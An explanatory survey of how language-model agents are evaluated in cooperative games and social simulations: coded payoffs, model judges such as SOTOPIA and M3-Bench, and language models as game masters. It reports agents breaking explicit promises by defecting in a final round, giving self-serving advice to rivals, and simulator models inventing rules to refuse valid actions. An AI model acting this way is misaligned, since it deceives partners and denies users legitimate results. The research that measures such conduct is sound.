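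In Pub Coordination, a non-competitive game, friends each choose a pub for the evening. They have favourite pubs but also want to be with their friends. Before choosing, they can meet to negotiate and share information, such as news that a pub has unexpectedly closed. Each friend then picks from a short list, so code could easily record who went where and which pubs were open. As an invented payoff rule, suppose everyone gets one point for each friend in the same pub and one more for being in their favourite. If Mara loves the Fox and her three friends all go to the Swan, she gets 1 point for going to the Fox alone and 3 for joining them. If the Swan has closed and only she knows, the most useful thing she can do is tell them, but the score would reflect this only through where they end up.

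Haggling takes place in the invented town of Fruitville, where two to four merchants negotiate prices over several rounds. Smith and colleagues say that the payoffs encourage agreement but leave a tension between personal gain and the partner's willingness to deal. The merchants bargain in free text, and their decisions are the price and whether to accept it. Unlike the single episode with Mara and Tobias, repeated rounds allow one deal to affect the next. A buyer who gets a crate for 2 coins today, leaving the seller with no profit, may find the same seller less willing tomorrow.

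Haggling also shows a limit of Schelling's reduction. Accepting or refusing is a binary choice, but the price can vary. If cooperation means reaching a deal, a sale at 2 and a sale at 5 both count as cooperation, even though the buyer gets all the gain at 2 and the seller gets all of it at 5.

Labor Collective Action fits Schelling's scheme much better. Each day, workers decide whether to strike or go to work. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise wages, and all the workers benefit, including those who kept working. The story also includes wage cuts and a labour organiser. The workers can plead, threaten and make promises in free text, but the outcome depends on how many strike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four workers earn 2 coins a day, and that a one-day strike by three of them raises the wage to 3 for the next nine days. Each striker loses 2 coins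 and gains 9, while the worker who didn't strike gains 9 and loses nothing. If only two strike, they lose 2 coins each and the wage stays at 2. Because the scenario runs over several days, workers can also learn who broke a promise to strike.

In State Formation, raiders threaten two villages, and the village elders must negotiate an alliance, satisfy influential people in their own village and carry out what they agree. The elders negotiate in free text, but each village's contribution to a public good, such as a common defence, can be counted. Smith and colleagues quote an elder called Ella who wants to discuss joint patrols before cultural exchange. Her proposal has no value in coins or points until a designer gives it one, and to check whether the villages kept their treaty, a tester must compare its words with what they later did. Of the five scenarios, this one probably loses the most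 when a designer reduces it to a few choices.

The organisers generated variations of all five by changing the time, the place and the number of players. This is much easier when the incentives are separate from the story, because they can move a strike to another town and century without rewriting the payoff rule.

### How the contest computed its scores

Smith and colleagues formally define a substrate as a set of possible states, what each player can observe and do, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. They deliberately leave rewards out of this definition. They add the score separately and describe it in three different ways.

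Its protocol uses the proportion of agents playing jointly cooperative strategies. Smith and colleagues present this as an ideal standard that a real contest can only approximate. Their appendix gives a more practical account, in which every environment had a reward model based on a language model. This reward model assigned numerical scores according to the outcomes that the game master generated. In the results, they rescale the raw scores with a theoretical minimum and maximum for each scenario:

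$$s = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} \qquad (9)$$

Here *x* is the raw score and *s* is the rescaled one, which runs from 0 to 1.

A theoretical maximum is only weak evidence of a payoff rule in code, because although a designer can work one out from a formula, a language model that rates outcomes from 1 to 5 also has one. Smith and colleagues replaced any raw score of minus infinity with the scenario's minimum, which is slightly stronger evidence of code, since a model that rates outcomes on a fixed scale would be unlikely to produce minus infinity. Ordinary arithmetic probably produced at least some of the scores, but the paper does not say how scoring was divided between code and a language model.

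The division affects how far anyone can trust the scores. Unlike a formula, a language model may score the same decisions differently from one run to the next, and it may score a persuasive account of a bad deal above a dull account of a good one. The definitive source for each scenario's rule is version 1.8.9 of Concordia, which the organisers used and have kept public. Examples written for later versions may not match it, because version 2.0 reorganised the library. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, version 2.0 also added support for checkpointing, which saves the state of a simulation so that a tester could start two different agents from the same moment in a negotiation.

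A rescaled score can be misread even when the payoff is fully coded. In the apple example, Mara's worst result is 0 and her best is 4, which she gets only if Tobias sells at a loss. When she buys at 3 coins, she gains 2, which is two thirds of the joint gain, but equation 9 gives her only 0.5 because it compares her gain with that maximum of 4. If the builder removed the 1-coin offer, her maximum would fall to 3 and the same purchase would score 0.67.

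### Environments that fix the actions more tightly

Other environments leave even less for a game master to interpret. An early one is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues presented in 2024 in *Cooperate or Collapse*. According to Willis and colleagues, it gives language-model agents a common resource and assesses how sustainably they use it. Later groups repeated the study in other languages, adapted the framework to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and extended the scenarios to test the effect of a punishment mechanism. Such reuse is one practical advantage of fixed rules, since a new team can change one thing and compare its results with the old ones.

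*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) goes further by making agents use energy to think. Five language models share a small economy, each with its own store of energy. Each simulated day, an agent picks one of three actions: attempt a job, donate energy to another agent, or do nothing. An agent whose energy reaches zero stops acting until another agent donates some.

The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, so code can mark them. A correct answer earns 200 units of energy on an easy question, 500 on a medium one and 800 on a hard one, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If several agents solve the same question, they split the reward. Two agents that solve the same hard question get 400 each, instead of the 800 each they would get from solving different hard questions.

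Agents also pay for every token they generate, a token being a word or part of a word. The cost of one call to a model is:

$$C = k \cdot T \cdot S^{\alpha} \qquad (10)$$

*T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. The constant *k* is 0.015, and the exponent *α* is normally 0.5. If a 4-billion-parameter model spends 5,000 tokens on an easy question, it pays 150 units and gains 50 overall if it answers correctly. A 9-billion-parameter model pays 225 units for the same number of tokens and loses 25 overall even if it answers correctly.

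The agents still talk before they decide. Each recommends an action to every agent and gives a short reason. No agent has to follow the advice, and the words use energy like any others.

This structure makes controlled comparisons straightforward. Hansen and colleagues ran a baseline of up to 30 rounds with 12 jobs a day, then changed one feature at a time: they removed the discussion, removed the agents' memory, halved the number of jobs, or set *α* to 0 so that all models spent the same energy per token. Every version used the same five random seeds, so versions with the same number of jobs offered the same sequence of jobs for a given seed. The larger models spent more energy than they earned even without the size penalty, so the penalty cannot fully explain their losses. Separating its effect from other causes would be much harder in an open scene, where runs soon diverge.

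The results on generosity need more caution. The competitive prompt instructed each agent to maximise its own energy, while the cooperative prompt instructed it to maximise the group's total. Under the cooperative prompt, agents started donating energy to reactivate others, sometimes shutting themselves down as a result. The instruction therefore changed their behaviour, but this is little evidence of how generous they would be without it. A donation also doesn't increase the group's total by itself, since it only moves energy between agents. It helps only if the revived agent then earns more than it spends, which the larger models on average did not, so frequent donations could accompany a lower total.

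Willis and colleagues removed conversation and reduced every decision to cooperate or defect. They asked a model once for a strategy in plain language, rather than asking it for each move, and then had the same model turn that strategy into a Python program, which played the game. They used three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and told them, in several wordings, to be either selfish or collective in outlook. This produced 9,216 programs. The programs need no further model calls, so groups of up to 256 could play each other with little computation. A developer can also read a program and reject it before anyone uses it.

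Their third game, a shared resource such as a forest, shows how much a tester can calculate when the actions are this simple. Each player harvests either with restraint or intensively, and the harvest depends on the current stock *S*:

$$\pi_i = \frac{S}{2n}(1 + \mathbf{1}_{D}), \qquad S' = \frac{S\,n_c}{2n}, \qquad S_{\text{next}} = \min\!\left(S' + 2S'\left(1 - \frac{S'}{k}\right),\, k\right) \qquad (11)$$

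*S*′ is what remains after the harvest, and *k* is now the most that the forest can hold. Suppose four players share a full forest of 16 units. If all show restraint, each takes 2, half the forest remains, and it grows back to 16. If one player harvests intensively and takes 4, only 6 units remain and the forest recovers to 13.5, so everyone's next harvest is smaller. If all four harvest intensively, they take 4 each and leave nothing to grow back.

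Over the study's 20 rounds, the lowest total this group can collect is 16 units, which it gets by stripping the forest at once. The highest is 168, which it gets if everyone shows restraint for 19 rounds and then takes all they can in the last. A group that shows restraint in all 20 rounds collects 160 and scores about 0.95 on the scale from worst to best. A tester who hadn't calculated the maximum might well have given that group full marks.

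Binary choices also let Willis and colleagues test the programs exhaustively. They couldn't have done this for every sentence that Tobias might say to Mara. In a four-player game, a program is told only how many of the other three cooperated in the last round, so each round has four possible results. Over seven rounds, a program might have to respond to any of 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4,096 = 5,461 histories. The researchers ran every program on all of them, 30 times each because some programs make random choices. They could therefore measure how a program responds after a betrayal even if no betrayal had happened in an actual game.

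In the last part of the study, 512 simulated users copied whichever combination of model and outlook seemed to earn others more. In larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish, with low total payoffs. This is evidence about assistants that can't talk to each other and whose users imitate success. Willis and colleagues had such a case in mind, in which many assistants share an online service that slows down for everyone when too many use it heavily. It doesn't show what four workers would do if they could discuss a strike first.

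### What the designer decides in advance

A two-option list suits the online service, because an assistant can do little except use the service heavily or hold back. A sealed-bid auction would also lose little if a tester reduced it to numbers. A strike would lose more, because workers have other options, such as working slowly on purpose, starting a fund for those who lose wages, or offering the boss a trial month at higher pay. If the list contains only "strike" and "work", the agents can discuss these plans but can't carry them out. A worker who wants to go slow has to pick "work", and is recorded the same way as a worker who sided with the boss.

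While they talk, Mara can promise to pay Tobias 3 coins now and another on Friday. But the payoff rule doesn't include a Friday payment, so she can neither keep nor break that promise. A tester would see that she bought something cheaply, but not whether she would have paid the fourth coin, which is the interesting question.

Hansen and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with sabotage. Their standard list contained no way to harm another agent directly, so the standard runs could not show whether any agent would. They added a cheap sabotage action in a separate experiment, and agents rarely chose it. But in the competitive setting, some agents used their recommendations to others in self-serving ways. The designers had listed sabotage as the harmful act to look for, while the more subtle conduct appeared in the part of the environment where agents could write their own words. (Whether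 adding an option to a list also makes agents more likely to choose it is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

Control also takes programming. The United Nations University, which describes a web application for building Concordia simulations without code, reports that standard examples with two to four agents need 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, and that examples with custom game masters and payoff logic reach 1,600. A designer who wants to allow loans, strike funds and slow work has to write rules for each and for their combinations.

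One compromise is to add "something else" to the list and let the agent describe what it wants to do. The worker can then choose to go slow. But the payoff rule has no value for a slow day's work, so a person or a language model still has to read the description and assign a payoff.

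## Rating conduct instead of counting money: the case for judges

Instead of assigning a monetary value to a worker's account of a slow day, a reader could rate her conduct, such as whether she kept her word to the strikers or lied to the boss. A language model can answer such questions about thousands of transcripts, and there are good reasons to prefer its answers to a count of money.

The coins an agent earns depend on its partner as well as its own conduct. Suppose Mara uses the same words and the same opening offer with two apple sellers. One sells her a crate for 2 coins, and the other holds out for 4. If she resells each crate for 5, she gains 3 coins from the first deal and 1 from the second. Some conduct, such as passing on a secret that Tobias told her, doesn't change her balance.

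Outcomes can also hide intentions. Xie, Shi and colleagues point out in *M3-BENCH* (2026) that an agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit its partner's trust at a critical moment. A tester who looks only at how often the agent cooperated could mistake it for a generous player.

### SOTOPIA

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *SOTOPIA*, an environment in which every score is a rating of the transcript. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers checked by hand. Each character has an occupation, personality traits, values, a decision-making style and a secret. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

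In one scenario, a person on a patio is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so no price satisfies both. Neither sees the other's goal. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secrets, while strangers see none of it.

The two agents take turns, up to 20 in all. On each turn an agent chooses to speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave, and it writes the content of the first three in its own words. The program adds each action to the history, and no game master decides whether it succeeds.

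Afterwards, GPT-4 rates each agent on seven dimensions, giving a written reason and a whole-number score for each. The dimensions for secrets and social rules have no positive scores because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and decent behaviour as the baseline.

To check the judge, they had people rate about 200 of the episodes, with two raters for each. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human average, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. The last column shows how much the human raters agreed with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

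| Dimension | What the judge rates | Scale | Correlation, model playing | Correlation, human playing | Agreement among humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial and material benefits | Gains or losses, short-term and long-term | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
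| Believability | Whether the agent acted naturally and in character | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | Whether it learned something new and important | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | Whether it broke norms or laws | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secret | Whether it kept its secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | none given | 0.95 |

These figures weaken the case for judges. GPT-4 agreed most closely with the human raters on goals and money, which are outcomes that code could often have checked. The correlations are weakest for secrets, social rules and knowledge, and the first two are the kind of conduct that counting money misses.

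The correlation for secrets is low partly because the scores hardly varied. The four models that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged between −0.07 and −0.14 on that scale, so nearly all the scores must have been 0. With so little variation, human raters agree almost automatically, and a few disputed episodes can sharply lower the correlation. But GPT-4 also tended to rate agents higher than people did on secrets and social rules, where leniency is most harmful to a tester who wants to catch misconduct. The human raters barely agreed with each other on relationships and believability, so it is unclear which ratings a perfect judge would have matched.

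The human ratings used as the standard also came from a somewhat selected group. Zhou and colleagues accepted 43 of 235 applicants and turned away those whose ratings correlated poorly with the researchers' own. A judge that agrees with the remaining raters is therefore agreeing with people who already rated the episodes much as the researchers did.

In the 2023 results, which are now dated, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 out of 10 for goal completion, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 6.45, Llama-2-70b-chat at 5.38 and MPT-30b-chat at 4.10. On the 20 hardest tasks it scored 4.85 with human partners, while people scored about 6. Weak partners also lowered the scores of strong models. In one episode GPT-4 failed to find a mutual friend because Llama-2 kept ignoring its questions. Rating the transcript therefore doesn't remove the partner's influence, at least when one of the ratings is for goal completion.

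The environment has stayed in use longer than those models, and *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) describes it as widely adopted. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) defines an overall score as the plain average of the seven dimensions, which lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another. Suppose an agent reveals a damaging secret, for a score of −7, and thereby raises its goal score from 3 to 10. Its average is the same as if it had kept the secret and its goal score had stayed at 3. *SOTOPIA-π* also used GPT-4's ratings to train agents, and an agent trained that way may learn whatever behaviour the judge wrongly rewards.

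### Actions, reasons and messages

Xie and colleagues count actions with code and use judges for the rest. Their benchmark, M3-Bench, has 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict. The games get harder over four levels: single encounters between two players, repeated encounters, group dilemmas, and games with hidden information such as Werewolf and simplified poker. Agents play with and without conversation and give a written reason for each action.

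Code calculates how often an agent cooperates or retaliates, among other measures. Claude Opus 4.5 scores the agents' written reasons on qualities such as self-interest, planning and attention to what others may do. A model judge also sorts every message into one of 15 categories, including promises, threats and concessions. The benchmark then compares what agents said with what they did next.

Eleven models and 50 people took part. These are some of the average scores out of 100 on the hardest level:

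| Player | Actions | Stated reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which reason at length before they answer, gave the best reasons but sent much weaker messages. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". Someone who saw only the first column would think GPT-5 pro was slightly better than people at these games and would miss its poor communication.

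They summarise the mismatch with the standard deviation of the three scores:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(b-\mu)^2 + (r-\mu)^2 + (c-\mu)^2\right]} \qquad (12)$$

Here *b*, *r* and *c* are the scores for behaviour, reasons and communication, each divided by 100, and *μ* is their average. In the poker game, GPT-5 pro scored 88, 92 and 60, giving a *σ* of about 0.14. People scored 72, 70 and 68, giving a *σ* of about 0.02. Xie and colleagues conclude that people are more coherent. That seems too strong, since a player who is equally mediocre at all three also gets a low *σ*, even if what it says doesn't match what it does. The comparison of promises with later actions is better evidence of coherence.

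The judged scores also change the ranking of the models only slightly. Xie and colleagues compared their standard ranking with one based only on actions and found a rank correlation of 0.85. With 11 models, this means that about four of the 55 pairs swap places. The top three models stay the same. So the judges are more useful for explaining where a model is weak than for choosing the best one.

### A judge inside the scene

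A judge can rate how an agent handles an insult only if someone insults the agent. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the judge into the scene as a character. The setting is a life-simulation game about a family of five, and the 32 criteria include whether a character carries out a simple household request.

To test that criterion, the judge might play a relative who asks for a cup of coffee, then watch what the other character does over the following turns. A character that agrees but then wanders off fails. The judge returns a pass, a fail or "insufficient", and it may try a different approach if the first produces too little evidence.

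Ryu and colleagues compared this design with two judges that could only read recordings of ordinary play. One read each recording once, and the other could search it. All three judges used GPT-5.4-mini and the same scoring rules. The test covered three kinds of character, from random rule-based ones to agents with memory and plans.

| Judge | Reached a verdict | Matched the human label | Human-labelled passes found | Human-labelled failures found |
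|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the recording once | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the recording | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Takes part in the scene | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

The second column counts "insufficient" as a miss, which penalises a judge for admitting that it saw nothing relevant. Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough accuracy for the cases each judge decided, which is 59% for the single reading, 74% for the search and 76% for the judge in the scene. Nearly all of the last judge's advantage over the searching judge therefore comes from seeing relevant evidence more often, as Ryu and colleagues argue. Its advantage was largest for conflict, where it matched the human label 96% of the time, compared with 17% for each of the other two. For memory, which depends on events spread over a long history, it matched the human label only 33% of the time.

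It also missed 57 of the 144 failures that people had identified, which is a lot for a tester mainly worried about bad conduct. Provoking an agent shows how it responds to an insult, but reveals little about how often such moments arise in ordinary use.

A judge that takes part in the scene can prompt the behaviour it is supposed to rate. If the criterion is whether a parent protects a child from a dangerous object, the judge mustn't warn the child first. A second model call checks each move the judge plans and rejects those that coach the target or do the right thing on its behalf. In an acceptable move, the judge tells the parent that the child is reaching for a kitchen knife, then leaves the parent to respond.

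### Faults in the judge

Critics worry that model judges give higher scores to fluent writing, or to writing in their own style. SOTOPIA was exposed to both problems because GPT-4 was both the judge and the highest-scoring player. Human raters produced a similar ranking, so favouritism can't explain all of GPT-4's lead.

The believability scores are more troubling. On the hardest tasks GPT-4 used 45.5 words a turn, against 16.8 for people, and it always repeated its partner's point before answering. The judge's instructions list needless repetition as a sign of unnatural behaviour. Yet the judge gave GPT-4 9.25 out of 10 for believability, and gave people 9.15 when they talked to GPT-4 and 9.10 when they talked to each other. The difference is too small to show favouritism, but a judge that gives nearly the same score to such different ways of talking measures naturalness only crudely.

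M3-Bench has a similar overlap, since Claude Opus 4.5 judged the stated reasons and was also one of the 11 models under test. It didn't lead on reasons, but it had the highest average for messages on all four levels, ahead of people. If it also judged the messages, as seems likely, it may have favoured its own style, though it may also have written the best messages. On the hardest level, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's reasons scored 16.5 points above people's, while its actions scored slightly below theirs. It may reason well but play badly, or the judge may be rewarding polished explanations.

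Xie and colleagues tested for these faults. Three experts rated 200 episodes and agreed strongly with the judge. A different judge model reproduced the main findings on part of the data, and the researchers found no statistically significant preference for longer reasons or for models from the judge's own company. These checks make a large bias less likely, but the benchmark's own creators ran them and acknowledge that some concern remains.

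Some remedies restrict what the judge may do. Classifying a message as a "promise" or a "threat" is less subjective than scoring it out of 10. Ryu and colleagues require the judge to support each pass or fail by citing something the target did, and they don't accept a polite acknowledgement as proof of good conduct. They also advise testers to keep a direct measure, such as a score or the time taken, as the main measure wherever one exists.

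A judge also needs facts that may not appear in the dialogue. Suppose Mara's story about her ill grandmother persuades Tobias to sell her the 20-coin lantern for 12. From the dialogue alone, the sale looks like an act of kindness between neighbours. If the judge also has Mara's biography, in which her grandmother is healthy, it can tell that Mara lied.

### When the purse and the transcript disagree

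One match in M3-Bench shows how much judged scores and game points can differ. Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a short conversation before each move, and both knew when the game would end. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The table compares the judged scores with the points Kimi would earn if its partner cooperated throughout, using the usual payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector).

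| Rounds | Points per round | Cooperative motive | Self-interest | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 3 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

Kimi earns more points in the last round than in any other and finishes with 32, instead of the 30 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. In the same round, every rating of its goodwill falls to its lowest level.

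The record of moves shows the defection without a judge. The judge adds information in rounds 4 to 9, when the moves and points are the same as before but its rating for self-interest nearly doubles. That increase could serve as a warning. However, the rating depends on the reasons Kimi wrote down, and Xie and colleagues caution that these may not reflect the computation behind Kimi's moves.

The conversation also affects how serious the defection is. Kimi kept a friendly tone but avoided a firm promise about the last round. In another example from M3-Bench, an agent wrote in round 9 that it would keep cooperating to the end, then defected in round 10. Against a cooperative partner, both would earn the same 5 points for defecting in the last round, but only the second agent broke an explicit promise.

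## Can a language model keep the state of the world correct?

Open outcomes are useful for testing only if the game master decides them consistently. If it deducts the price from one buyer's purse and forgets to deduct it from another's, their final balances partly reflect its mistakes. A game master can fail in four ways:

- It makes a wrong update. Mara buys a candle for 5 coins, and her balance stays at 12.
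- The state drifts. Tobias sells his last lantern in the morning, and by the afternoon he has one on the stall again.
- It accepts an outcome that the agent merely asserts. Mara writes "I find a purse of 100 coins", and the game master adds 100 to her balance.
- It is partial to one player. Two customers keep reaching for the last lantern at the same moment, and the same one always gets it.

These problems need different fixes. A ledger in code stops Mara's balance from drifting, but it will still add the 100 coins if the model reports the purse as found. When agents pick from a list and code computes the payoff, as in the apple sale, none of the four can change the payoff for a given set of picks.

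### Early game engines

AI Dungeon, one of the earliest games with a language model as game master, ran on a version of GPT-2 and didn't track the state of the world at all, according to *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025). In 2022, Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a model to track the state of Dungeons & Dragons games. They concluded that the task needed more than a language model, according to *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026).

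*RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models as complete game engines. In each of ten rounds, the model listed the events that took place, told the story, offered the player three actions and gave the new values of the state variables. A simulated player picked actions at random. Because each game defined its events and their effects formally, a program could check whether each event was allowed and whether the variables had changed correctly. The models wrote engaging stories but often broke the rules of the game, especially in long or complex scenarios. They also had trouble inventing sound rules. Of 100 games that GPT-4o designed, only 49 passed a check that every event could occur and that winning and losing were both possible. The models tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

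### EnvSimBench

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and more direct test. The researchers gave a language model the exact state of a small software environment, an action, and the code that carries out the action. The model had to predict the message the environment would return and every change to the state. The researchers then ran the code and compared the results with the model's predictions.

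The benchmark has 400 such cases from 167 environments, among them a fund manager's records, a booking calendar and a log of wildlife sightings. In 100 cases the action changes nothing, because the code rejects it or because it only looks something up. In the other 300 it changes between one and twelve entries. A predicted state counts as correct only if all of it matches the real one exactly. The message has its own score, which also requires an exact match.

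| Model | State correct, nothing changes | State correct, something changes | The same, with reasoning switched on | Message correct, something changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 23.0% | 24.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 100% | 22.7% | 24.0% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 22.0% | 81.7% |
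| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 19.0% | 68.7% |

A program that always predicted "no change" would score 100% in the first column, so the near-perfect scores there are weak evidence that the models can track the state of the world. When an action should have altered five or more entries, the models often predicted no change at all.

Accuracy depends heavily on how many things an action changes. In a larger set of 1,300 cases, with 100 for each number of changes, the models got the state right in 53% to 81% of cases with one change, 22% to 39% with two, and 1% to 6% with five, but scores recovered to between 6% and 24% with seven. In the original set, Liu and colleagues traced a similar recovery to repetitive actions, such as blocking a run of consecutive dates, where the model only has to repeat one pattern. So the number of different kinds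 of change matters more than the total number of changes.

Even a plain sale at Mara's market changes four things: her coins, Tobias's coins, her belongings and his stock. The seven models got only 11% to 19% of cases with four changes right, but a game master could do better on sales because the benchmark is harder than the market in some ways. Its states are larger, one wrong entry makes the whole answer wrong, and some entries are impossible to predict, such as the exact second at which the code ran. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved an unpredictable entry. GPT-5.4 got 48 of those 250 cases right, or 19%. Counting every failure that involved an unpredictable entry as correct would raise that to about 42% at most.

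The market is harder in other ways. EnvSimBench supplies the rules as code and the action as a precise command, whereas a game master has to work out from a sentence what Mara is attempting and which rules apply. The benchmark also starts each case from the correct state, so it measures wrong updates but, by design, not "state drift", which is Liu and colleagues' term for the loss of earlier changes over a long interaction.

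When an action should have created a new record, such as a log entry for returned equipment, failed predictions with three or more changes usually left it out. Models also invented reasons to refuse valid actions. The real code accepted an action that added three wildlife sightings to a log. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected the sightings as duplicates within one minute, although their times were more than eleven days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected the latitudes, which were valid. A game master with this fault could refuse to let Mara buy a candle she can afford, and a reader would see only that she went home without one.

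A message can also be correct when the state is wrong. For DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, at least half of the wrong states in cases with three or more changes came with a fully correct message. Claude and MiniMax had low message scores mostly because they left out the formatting wrapper around the text. At the market, Mara would read that she had paid 5 coins for the candle while the record still showed 12. A model judge that rated only the transcript could not detect this error.

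These were models available in spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. Turning on reasoning helped DeepSeek a good deal and the others little. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on 6,230 examples of this task. It scored 45.3% on state overall, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, but it too was nearly always wrong when there were five or six changes.

### How small errors add up

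A game master with a much better record than these models could still spoil most of its episodes. If each update is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that an episode of *n* updates contains no error is:

$$P(\text{no error}) = p^n, \qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36 \qquad (13)$$

At 98% accuracy, then, only about 36% of 50-update episodes are free of errors.

| Accuracy per update | Error-free episodes, 10 updates | Error-free episodes, 50 updates |
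|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The 81% is the best result in EnvSimBench's larger set for actions with a single change.

Real errors are probably not independent. Suppose the game master is always right in half of the scenes and 96% right in the other half, perhaps because those scenes involve barter. The average is still 98%, but about 56% of 50-update episodes are now error-free, because the errors are concentrated in fewer of them. But an early error can persist. If the game master forgets to deduct 5 coins in the second turn, Mara's balance stays 5 coins too high even if every later sum is correct, and she may buy something she can't afford.

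Averaging over many runs helps only with errors that affect all agents alike. Suppose the game master forgets to deduct the price in 2% of purchases, and each purchase costs 20 coins. An agent that buys 50 things gains 20 coins from this on average, while one that buys 10 things gains 4. The busier agent gets a false lead of 16 coins, and more runs make that lead look more certain.

### A simulator with an explicit starting state

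Liu and colleagues tested single updates. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, used a language model to simulate the environment for whole tasks, which averaged about 16 actions. The tasks come from 100 kinds of professional work, such as triage in an emergency department. The simulator starts with written rules, a list of available actions, and an explicit starting state with a note on what each field means (for example, that the remaining stock falls after each booking). After that, the simulator has to work out the current state from the conversation so far, because no program keeps track of it.

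The researchers ran the same eight agents with each of three models as the simulator. The agents completed 67.9% of tasks on average when Gemini-3-Flash-Preview simulated the environment, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents under all three simulators, so a model that performs well as an agent evidently won't necessarily simulate an environment well.

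Some of GPT-5.2's failures are clear. In the triage task, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms that weren't in the specification, and the agent failed the task because it used one of them. In another task, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off a staff list. A third example is more debatable. GPT-5.2 refused a return because the 30-day window had passed, which Hu and colleagues count as an invented rule. But the order did have a 30-day window, and a real shop might well have refused. The researchers had also used Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to run the environment when they built the tasks and checked that they were solvable, so part of the gap between the two models may come from tasks that suit how Gemini fills in details.

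Changing the simulator affected agents' rankings less than their scores. Of the 28 pairs of agents, 24 came out in the same order with Gemini as the simulator as with Qwen. GPT-5.2 agreed with Gemini on 21 pairs, even though it cut the average score by more than half. This is reassuring for a tester who only wants to separate very good agents from very bad ones, but less so for close comparisons, because the four disagreements between Gemini and Qwen all involved mid-ranked agents with similar scores.

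Hu and colleagues also deliberately had the simulator return incomplete or outdated data without warning, twice per task and for two actions each time. These silent faults lowered average completion for nine agents from 67.5% to 53.4%, whereas visible errors such as timeouts lowered it only to 62.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were less than a point apart in the clean environment, but with silent faults Gemini lost 9 points and Claude lost nearly 18. An agent could recover from these faults by asking again, but that doesn't work when the ledger itself contains the wrong balance.

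### Free text and coded updates

Góngora and colleagues studied a middle course between a model that decides everything and a fixed list of actions. It builds on PAYADOR, a system that they introduced in 2024. Classic text adventures have a rule for each action, such as "open" or "take". PAYADOR has rules for the changes that actions can cause, and it lets the player describe any action at all. A turn works as follows:

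1. Code holds the state, which consists of characters, items and locations.
2. The player writes what their character does, in any words.
3. A language model reads the state, the player's sentence and a list of possible changes, and proposes those that apply.
4. Code checks each proposed change against the state and carries it out if it is valid.

The 2026 version allows three changes: an item moves, a blocked location opens, or the player's character goes somewhere else. This could handle an unplanned trade in the market. If Mara offers her scarf for the lantern, the model can propose moving the scarf to Tobias and the lantern to Mara, and the code will check that each owns what they are handing over. A builder who wants the trade to require Tobias's consent has to add a check for that.

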